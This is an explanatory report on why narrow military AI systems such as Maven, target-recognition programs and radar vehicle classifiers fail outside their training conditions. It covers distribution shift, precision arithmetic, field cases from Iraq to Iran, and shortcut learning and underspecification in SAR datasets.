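# Assurance of narrow military AI systems that fail outside their training conditions

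## What does it mean for a military AI system to fail outside its training conditions?

A narrow AI system is a machine-learning system built for one task, such as detecting vehicles in images. Armed forces already use many of them. Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video so analysts know where to look. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, some narrow and some not, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

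A narrow military AI system learns from examples. Its training conditions are the range of scenes, sensors, objects and behaviour in those examples. It fails outside them when it encounters something beyond that range and makes more errors, or worse ones, than its test results suggested. The failure is often hard to notice. For example, a vehicle detector over unfamiliar ground still draws boxes and gives them confidence scores, so an operator may not realise that anything is wrong.

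### From labelled images to a score

Take a detector for drone video. A contractor collects, say, 20,000 frames from summer flights over a training area, and annotators draw a box round every vehicle and name its type. Before any learning happens, the team puts some frames aside for testing. The usual share is 10 to 30%, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). (Developmental testing is testing during development, to find faults and check specifications.)

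The remaining frames go into training. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, hundreds of millions in some vision models. An algorithm repeatedly runs the function on training frames, measures how far the output is from the annotators' boxes and labels, and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference. During training, the team checks the model on a validation portion of the data, which also guides design choices, and stops when the score on that portion no longer improves. The team waits until training is finished to test the model on the frames it set aside. If those frames show 1,000 vehicles and the detector finds 900, its recall, the share of real objects that a model detects, is 90%.

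The test frames should be separate from the training frames. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam paper along with the answers. But the two sets also have to be related, or the test would be like examining a student of French on the history of art.

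The set-aside frames are new to the model only in a limited sense, because they come from the same flights and camera as the training frames and often show the same parked trucks. The department advises testers to verify that the portions are statistically similar. Testing on such frames is a fair check of whether the model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform over a snow-covered town in another country. The 90% estimates average performance over the distribution that supplied both sets of frames, so it applies to a mission only if the mission's frames come from that distribution too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, calls this condition the "closed-world assumption".

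The Department of Defense warns that if test data is too similar to training data, the results may not apply to the conditions the system will meet. Making the test harder does not easily solve this problem, because if the two sets differ too much, the model may fail and the testers learn little. Researchers are still working out how to measure the right degree of difference.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed dataset and scoring rule for comparing models, has the same limit because its score measures performance only on the images in it. So does an independent test set, which a separate tester withholds from the developer. Withholding the data stops the developer from tuning a model to the test, but the test covers other geography or weather only if somebody collected data under those conditions. For that reason, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for independent test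 sets to include out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those in the training data. The manual comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing independently of the programmes that build the systems. In operational testing, typical users try a system in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission.

### Four ways the world can differ from the data

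Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It is common in aerial imagery. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that vehicle detectors trained on images from one region fail to generalise well to others. It lists differences in the environment, the layout of towns and roads, the types of vehicle, and the resolution, lighting and angle of the images. Distribution shift also affects infrared imagery, which armed forces use to see at night. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts both between infrared drone datasets and within single ones.

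*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, gives a rough idea of how much worse standard detectors do on aerial photographs than on ground-level ones. Cascade R-CNN does 50% worse on a drone dataset than on two ground-level datasets, and Faster R-CNN loses 30% on a different aerial dataset. The survey attributes the drop to altitude and camera characteristics. Part of it is probably not due to unfamiliarity, since a person a few pixels high is hard for any detector to find, even one trained on such images. The comparison still matters for drone work because most labelled vehicle images come from satellites or ground cameras, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026). A ready-made model may therefore be outside its training conditions from a drone's first flight.

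There are several kinds of shift, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let x be an image and y its correct label. Then p(x) is how often each sort of image appears, and p(y|x) is the probability that a label is correct given the image.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), that leaves the relationship between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), unchanged. For example, a truck in fog is still a truck, but foggy frames that were rare in the training data are now common. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) notes that fog in drone images blurs the features a detector relies on, which lowers its accuracy. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list less obvious causes, such as a worn camera mount that has begun to vibrate. In each case, the correct answers stay the same, but the model had few or no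 examples from which to learn them.

In label shift, the frequencies of the classes, p(y), change instead, while the way each class looks, p(x|y), stays the same. Missile launchers might make up one vehicle in ten at a test range but one in a thousand along a civilian road. The launchers look the same in both places, but the detector's alarms are far less trustworthy on the road, as the worked example below shows.

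In concept shift, the distribution of images, p(x), stays the same, but the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), changes. For example, annotators may have labeled pickup trucks as civilian before an armed group began using them to carry fighters. The same image may now need a different label, and a better camera would not help the system determine it.

Last, an object may belong to a class that the training data never contained, such as a new launcher or an inflatable decoy. A classifier with a fixed list of labels will either give the object one of those labels or miss it. Hodge and colleagues classify both this problem and changes in class frequency as label shift, but the two are better kept apart because they call for different repairs. If an analyst knows the new frequencies, they can correct much of the error by multiplying the model's probability for each class by the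 ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to sum to one. This correction cannot add a label that is missing from the list.

Real deployments mix these kinds of change. When a unit moves from a summer exercise to a winter front, the background, the proportion of military traffic and probably the types of vehicle all change at once. A system's inputs or performance can also change gradually after fielding, which is usually called drift. In war, some changes are deliberate, because an enemy who learns what the detector finds will try to look like something else.

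### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work and for which claims about it hold. For the drone detector, it might be "daylight, temperate countryside, 500 to 1,500 metres, the vehicle types on this list". The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British directive on military AI, defines the approved domain as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. For autonomous vehicles and similar systems that come from the civilian market, the ministry also wants teams to identify the "military delta", the gap between the perhaps benign conditions of the original design and those of military use.

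A model's stated domain is not the same as the range of conditions it handles competently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with nested regions. The largest, W, covers everything a system could encounter. W contains C, the operational design domain, and C contains M, the part of that domain that the model represents adequately. M contains scattered patches, labelled B, where the model is still wrong.

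Their example is a system that reads traffic signs for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C, because nobody promised that the system would read it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M. A sign falls in B if it was in the data but the model failed to learn it because of how its developers set up the training.

For the drone detector, a night flight is outside C. Light snow may be inside C, since the statement doesn't mention snow, but appear in only a dozen of 20,000 frames. White vans seen from directly overhead might be a B patch, if the model still confuses them with something else despite hundreds of examples.

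The most worrying conditions are those inside C but outside M. Errors in the B patches show up in ordinary testing, because the set-aside frames also contain white vans. A flight outside C breaks a written limit, so a careful operator can know about it. But when the team takes its test frames from the same 20,000 as its training frames, conditions missing from the training data are also missing from the test. If those frames contain no snow, the detector can still pass with paperwork that covers snow, and its first real test in snow will be a mission. Engineers have proposed OOD detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, partly to catch these cases.

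### What a shift does to the alarms

Recall is the share of targets that a detector finds. Two other measures describe its false reports. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-target objects that it flags.

If the drone system has already found 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, a classifier that identifies launchers with 90% recall will find 90 and miss 10. With a 2% false-alarm rate, it will also flag 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. An analyst will receive 288 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so precision is 31%.

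Now the conditions change, and recall drops to 60% while the false-alarm rate rises to 10%. The classifier finds 60 launchers, misses 40, and raises 990 false alarms, so its precision is about 6%. For each launcher found, the analyst now looks at more than 16 other vehicles, up from about two.

In general, if launchers make up a share s of the vehicles, recall is r and the false-alarm rate is f, then

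precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f).

Because s is small here, the second term in the denominator dominates. Precision would still be 23% if only recall had fallen, but it would be 8% if only the false-alarm rate had risen. When targets are rare, an increase of a few percentage points in the false-alarm rate causes most of the loss in precision.

The formula also shows that a test can mislead even when the imagery has not changed. Developers often give a rare class a larger share of the training data than it has in the world, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. The Ministry of Defence says that balanced data may require this. If the test frames keep the same proportions, the measured precision will be far too high. The table also includes such a test set, in which half of the vehicles are launchers.

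| 10,000 vehicles | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 5,000 launchers | 4,500 | 500 | 100 | 98% | 94% |
| In use, 100 launchers | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% | 98% |
| In use, new conditions | 60 | 40 | 990 | 6% | 90% |

The classifier's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in the first two rows, so the change between them is pure label shift. Precision falls by two thirds, while accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, rises. Accuracy is misleading here because nearly all the vehicles are easy to identify as something other than launchers. A program that never reported a launcher would be 99% accurate. The Department of Defense gives the similar example of a predictor that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

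### What an error costs, and what assurance adds

A developer can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a stricter threshold for raising an alarm produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The right balance depends on the system's task.

In imagery analysis, which is what Maven does, a false alarm takes an analyst seconds or minutes to dismiss, and a miss may be caught on the next pass. The danger is that analysts lose real finds among false ones, or stop looking. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, can sit much closer to a weapon, so a false alarm may lead to a strike on a bus. In mine hunting, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a missed mine can sink a ship, while a false contact on the seabed takes up some of a diver's or remote vehicle's time. In drone guidance, the software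 may steer the last stretch of an attack, with little or no time for a person to check it. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine. Security screening covers huge numbers of people and bags, almost none of them carrying a weapon, so most alarms are false even at a low false-alarm rate, and staff have to work through them while a queue builds up.

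Accuracy, precision and recall describe how a model performed on a particular set of data. Assurance is evidence and argument that justify a stated level of confidence in a system for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of them from the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. This definition requires that the system is operating within its defined scope. The structured argument, with its evidence, is called an assurance case. Dstl adds that a good assurance case includes evidence against the system, gathered by trying to make it misbehave, and that even then assurance is not a guarantee.

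The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk. Dstl breaks risk down into the likelihood of a failure and its consequences, with exposure growing as more systems run for longer. The Ministry of Defence likewise asks for assurance in proportion to the risk from incorrect outputs. It accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong answers if the overall outcome is acceptable, and it rules out AI where the assurance itself is too uncertain.

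The launcher classifier could be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another with the same performance figures. Precision of 31% may be acceptable in an aid to analysts, because they open 288 images instead of 10,000 and find 90 launchers. If a munition attacked whatever the classifier flagged, about two in three attacks at that precision would be aimed at other vehicles. Under the new conditions, more than nine in ten would be.

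## What has happened when military systems met new conditions?

Armed forces publish little about how their AI systems perform in the field, so most available figures come from journalists or officials' remarks. The best-documented failure involves an older weapon that used no machine learning, the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

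### Patriot over Iraq

The Patriot missile system's software classified radar tracks using rules written by engineers. In March 2003 it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery shot the aircraft down, killing both men aboard. The British defence ministry suspected that a power failure had disabled the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, which identifies an aircraft as friendly to radars. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the ministry also found fault with Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training. SpaceNews reported that a Patriot missile struck a US Navy aircraft soon afterwards.

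The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, investigated both losses and released a summary of its classified report. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned in training to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries had to pick out nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft.

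This is the same rare-target problem as in the launcher example. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and it fired on two friendly aircraft. Only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in a mistaken shot, yet two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were directed at friendly aircraft. The board pointed out that with 60 batteries deployed, there were possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could cause deaths.

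The crowded sky was one cause. The friend-or-foe system also "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and weak communications left some batteries isolated. The board recommended giving operators more control but still judged the missile defence a "substantial success".

### Two trials of learned detectors

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data.

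The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a test score, so the headline doesn't describe a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The size of the drop is unknown because the article reports only that the program had done well under perfect conditions. Simpson didn't say how many images were used, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the result can't show which of them caused the errors. The gap between confidence and accuracy still matters, because an operator who saw 90% on the screen would have had no reason to doubt answers that were mostly wrong.

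Nobody was trying to fool the program in that test, but US Marines did try to fool a person detector in a trial that Paul Scharre, a writer on military AI, recounts in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to a summary in WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a team spent a week training the detector to identify Marines in the field. On the test day, Marines reached it unnoticed by moving and covering themselves in unfamiliar ways. A Task & Purpose article on the book traces the technology to Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

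The trial involved one squad and an experimental device, and the published summaries give no detection rate, so the evidence is anecdotal. It is still useful because the Marines didn't need to tamper with the software or understand how it worked, and an enemy could do the same.

### Maven in Somalia, the Philippines and Ukraine

Maven has a longer record because the same programme moved from one environment to another. Much of that record comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book on the project in 2026. She conducted hundreds of interviews, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book (Kraus, 2026).

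Maven's algorithms were first used in the field in Somalia at the end of 2017. They assessed each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The algorithms also marked far too much, and analysts soon stopped using them. Operators later found the software more useful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus.

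An early press account was much more favourable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, put accuracy at about 80% a week after combat trials began. The two figures may describe different versions or places, but they could also both be true of the same software, because "accuracy" in print could mean either the share of objects found or the share of detections that are correct. If a video shows 100 people and vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 90 other things, its recall is 80%, but 53% of its detections are wrong.

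Software with that error rate can still help. During one live raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Maven's algorithms also performed poorly in unfamiliar environments. Their early training footage came largely from the Middle East, and they eventually became good enough for desert conditions. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or find objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30%, then began to recover after the Maven team gathered new imagery and had the vendors retrain the models, though Manson gave no final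 score.

Maven had become useful in Ukraine by May 2022. Kraus reports that, with its help, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These counts don't show how many of the 267 were correct or how many targets Maven missed.

### What the 60% figure measures

The most widely repeated Maven figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) says that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. A 2026 Air Force Times article attributes the figures to Pentagon data but describes them more broadly, saying that Maven correctly identifies "objects" about 60% of the time and drops below 30% in "adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility".

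A score for tanks in snow would support a much narrower claim than a score for all objects in all bad weather. Neither article names the tester, the number of images or the scoring rule, so a reader can't tell whether 60% is recall, precision or something else. The mix of conditions is also unclear. If the 60% is an average that includes snow, Maven scored above 60% on the remaining images, by an amount that depends on the number of snowy images.

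The human figure of 84% is also hard to interpret. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% may come from a later test, perhaps of a different group. It is also unclear whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images, so the 24-point gap may not accurately measure how far the software lags behind people.

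Newer reporting contains fewer numbers. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. By the summer of 2025, it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). But on a drone boat with one camera, a splash of seawater on the lens could interrupt tracking, and Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone would want. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that in deserts such as those of western Iraq, the weather can abruptly change the landscape and lower Maven's accuracy.

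*Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the US think tank SCSP, describes computer vision as mature and attributes its limited use to slow adoption. The report is referring to two functions, detecting changes from a known baseline and tracking objects such as vehicles and launchers over time. Change detection may well work reliably over ground that a satellite has photographed many times. That would not contradict Manson's account of failures in new terrain, where there may be no such baseline and few labelled examples.

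### Drones in Ukraine

The most encouraging battlefield figures come from drones that steer themselves at the end of an attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that AI guidance had raised their success rate to around 70 to 80%, so an attack could often succeed with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine (Breaking Defense, 2025).

In these systems a person selects the target, and the software flies only the final approach. Following an object that someone has already pointed out is easier than finding and identifying one, which probably explains part of the result. A vehicle type missing from the training data matters less when a human does the recognition, and a drone that can finish the flight alone is less vulnerable to jamming. The 70 to 80% figure is good evidence that this division of labour works, but it isn't directly comparable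 with Maven's 60%.

Results are worse when the software must find the target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. He thought it would work well in a large offensive, where vehicles are in the open. His company sells semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do, but his figure is an interview remark rather than a test result.

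Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing for a possible war in the Pacific. Unfamiliar conditions are one reason, but the algorithms also arrived late and were difficult to fit to different drones, and some manufacturers preferred their own algorithms.

Outsiders have little chance of checking such accounts. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, pointed Breaking Defense to a Forbes article on the technology. He found its analysis plausible but had seen no independent confirmation and doubted there could be any.

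### Iran in 2026

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used Maven on a far larger scale than any earlier operation. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Maven now combines computer vision with Claude, a general-purpose language model, so only part of it is a narrow AI system. No accuracy figures for either part are public.

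On the first day of the war on Iran, a US missile struck an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 168 people. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the building had once belonged to a military base, and that a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. It also describes the school as part of an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

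On this evidence, the error at Minab came from an outdated label in records that people maintained, not from a detector misreading an unfamiliar scene. Retraining an image model would not have corrected that label. The case still resembles concept shift, because the same building needed a different label from the one it had years earlier.

Civilian deaths are also a poor substitute for accuracy data. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examined US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

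Most of that threefold rise reflects the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously required near certainty. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and operators had disconnected the first version of Maven, so some of the later strikes probably didn't involve it. The data doesn't support claims that Maven made strikes safer, but it can't show that Maven made them more dangerous either.

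### How common is this kind of failure?

These cases show that large drops in performance happen in real military programmes, but not how often. The public cases cover only a handful of systems, while the US Department of Defense alone has reported hundreds of AI uses. They became public because people died, a general mentioned a test, or a reporter persuaded insiders to talk.

This selection of cases could make military AI look either less or more reliable than it is. Routine successes, such as a detector that keeps working after a move to a new region, rarely make the news, and many failures stay secret. Maven has been exempt from public records requests for years, and even a favourable study, CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, treats the details of the system as unsuitable for publication.

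Repetition also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 2026 article in Air Force Times repeats Bloomberg's figures from 2024 and Simpson's from 2021, and it describes Simpson's 25% figure as a result from "real conditions" when it came from a test. Readers may take each new article as confirmation, even though there are no new measurements.

To measure a drop in performance, a tester needs two scores for the same system, one from familiar conditions and one from new conditions. Bloomberg's tank figures come closest to providing both, but they are hard to interpret without a sample size. If the snow score came from 20 tanks, of which Maven identified six, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 15 and 52%. With 1,000 tanks and the same score, the range would narrow to 27 to 33%. Estimating how common such failures are would require both scores for every system that moved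 to new conditions, including the systems nobody wrote about.

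## Why does a model that tests well fail when the scene changes?

Experiments with radar images measure a model's accuracy both at the sites where it trained and at new ones, which battlefield records mostly don't. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle. It got 96.8% right on new images from its training sites, but only 22.8% right on images from other sites. Such drops in accuracy have several causes, of which the image background is the best documented.

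### Shortcut learning

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether it belongs to the vehicle or to the ground beneath it. If every launcher in the training frames stands on gravel and every truck stands on grass, a model can score perfectly by telling gravel from grass. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The set-aside frames don't expose this shortcut, because the launchers in them stand on gravel too.

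A ship detector loses little by using water in the background as a clue, since ships will be on water wherever the system is used. Relying on the background becomes a problem when the link between clue and label holds only at the site where the data came from.

### MSTAR and the grass around the tanks

The most thoroughly studied case is MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into a picture. Metal edges and corners show up as bright points, and each vehicle casts a dark radar shadow. Echoes from the surrounding grass and soil form a speckled texture that radar engineers call clutter.

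The standard MSTAR test covers ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier. Networks train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the radar looked 17° below the horizontal) and are tested on images taken at 15°. Nearly all the public images show one flat grass site, and the same vehicles stood in the same positions for both sets, so almost nothing differs between them except the two-degree change in angle. Modern networks score about 99% on this test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, found that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

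Researchers have known for two decades that the grass around a vehicle can help a model identify it. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it reached over 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Belloni and colleagues blanked out parts of the test images for a trained classifier with 98% accuracy. Without the clutter, its accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it reached without the vehicle.

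Blanking may exaggerate the problem, because a vehicle on an empty background is unlike anything in the training data. Geng and colleagues ran a more realistic test by replacing the original clutter with different clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60%.

Shaya handled the difficulty differently, by training a separate network for each kind of image. One network received MSTAR images of 128 by 128 pixels with the central 96 by 96 blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. Another network received only a central square containing the vehicle and scored 98.5%. Many images can therefore be classified from either the ground or the vehicle, and a network given both may use either. Because of this overlap, the 73.3% score doesn't mean that the ground supplies three quarters of the usual score.

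Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to measure which one networks do use. They divided each image into clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S), and calculated how much each region adds to the network's score for the correct class. The amount depends on which other regions are present, so they averaged over all the combinations, using a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. For clutter it is

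φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)],

where v is the score when the image contains only the listed regions and faint noise fills the rest.

Clutter's share of the total ranged from 27 to 50% across eight networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, had the largest clutter share, 50%, and the smallest vehicle share, 27%, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied least on the vehicle.

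A model can identify a tank from the grass around it because the ground differed slightly from one vehicle to the next. Li and colleagues point to the height, density and water content of the vegetation, which all affect radar echoes. They also found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to its surroundings varied by class, and that the pattern was nearly the same in the training and test sets. When they evened out that ratio, clutter accounted for less of the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used its texture.

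### What happened in new scenes

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle at five kinds of site: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. To test the effect of a scene change, they trained a network on images from the sandstone and bare soil sites and tested it on images from the other three kinds of site. The scores were low, and they suspected that the background was the cause. Shaya checked this by removing the background.

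| Image shown to the network | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, training sites | ATRNet-STAR, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With the vehicle removed, the network still scored 75.6% at the training sites, so a larger and more modern dataset had the same shortcut. What the network had learned about the ground was nearly useless at new sites. It also hurt accuracy there, which rose by eight points when the network was given only the square around the vehicle.

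Those eight points are only a small part of the fall, because accuracy still dropped from 94.7% to 30.8% without the outer background. The surroundings still filled about two thirds of the remaining square, which was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle's bounding box was only 45. The new sites also contained trees and buildings that hid parts of vehicles or added their own echoes. The starting score is probably too high, since images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical and some may have been in both the training and test sets.

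### The network that learned the weather

People usually explain shortcut learning with an older story. A team trains a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network sorts 100 further photographs perfectly, then does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the forest photographs from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

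*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern, traces printed versions of the story back to the early 1990s and concludes that the incident probably never happened. The versions differ on the weather, the number of photographs and whose tanks they showed, and none leads back to an original report.

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin believed he had started the story about the tank-detecting network. In an email that appears in the blog post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled a talk from about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks in pictures. He had suggested at the talk that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but his email doesn't mention anyone checking this.

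The talk may have been based on a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal's group at Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method performed well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group's image processing removed overall brightness, so if this was the work Fredkin heard about, his suspicion was probably wrong.

The essay does list genuine cases. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described a project to recognise 54 classes of insect, in which student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by their bubbles. MSTAR is a better example of this problem than the tank story because several teams have measured the effect and anyone with the data can repeat the measurement.

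### Many models fit the same data

When a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data, every model trained on that data will tend to use it. Sometimes the shortcut and the intended feature predict equally well, and which one a model learns depends on chance.

Suppose every launcher in the training set is long and stands on gravel, while every other vehicle is short and stands on grass. Let a model's score for "launcher" be

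a × (long) + (1 − a) × (gravel),

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and the model raises an alarm above 0.5. For any value of a between 0 and 1, the model is perfect on the training data and on set-aside frames from the same site. Now put a launcher on grass. Its score is a, so a model with a = 0.6 finds every such launcher and a model with a = 0.4 finds none.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, varying only the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary choices such as the starting coefficients. The copies averaged 75.9%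 accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points.

On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. By chance, one copy might therefore score 24% and another 15%. Scores on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which copies would do better. The team found a similar problem in a medical model that reads photographs of the retina. Its copies agreed on images from familiar cameras but diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

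The radar results show a weaker version of this effect. The standard deviation across Shaya's three copies rose from 0.1 points at the training sites to 0.8 at the new ones, but scores fell by 74 points, so nearly all of the failure was common to the copies. The training recipe made more difference than the seed. Using networks from the same ConvNeXt family, Liu and colleagues scored 16.5% in the scene-change test, while Shaya scored 22.8%.

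Because of underspecification, a test result for a fielded system applies only to the set of coefficients that was tested. If a contractor retrains the vehicle detector on the same data, the new version may get the same benchmark score but perform differently in fog.

### Angle of view

A vehicle's appearance in a radar image also depends heavily on where the radar is. As the angle changes, different edges and corners send back the strongest echoes, and the shadow changes too. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, so a vehicle three metres high casts a shadow of about 11 metres at 15°, 5 metres at 30° and less than 2 metres at 60°.

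Shaya measured the effect of depression angle alone, which the Air Force test that Major General Simpson described could not do. Every network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, and only the angles of those images varied. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on other images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

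Accuracy varied widely around the averages. At a gap of 15°, it ranged from 37 to 73% depending on the angles involved, and models trained at lower angles did worst when tested at 60°. Shaya suggests that the radar signature changes fastest at steep angles but did not test this. Shadow length can't be the whole explanation, since it changes most at shallow angles.

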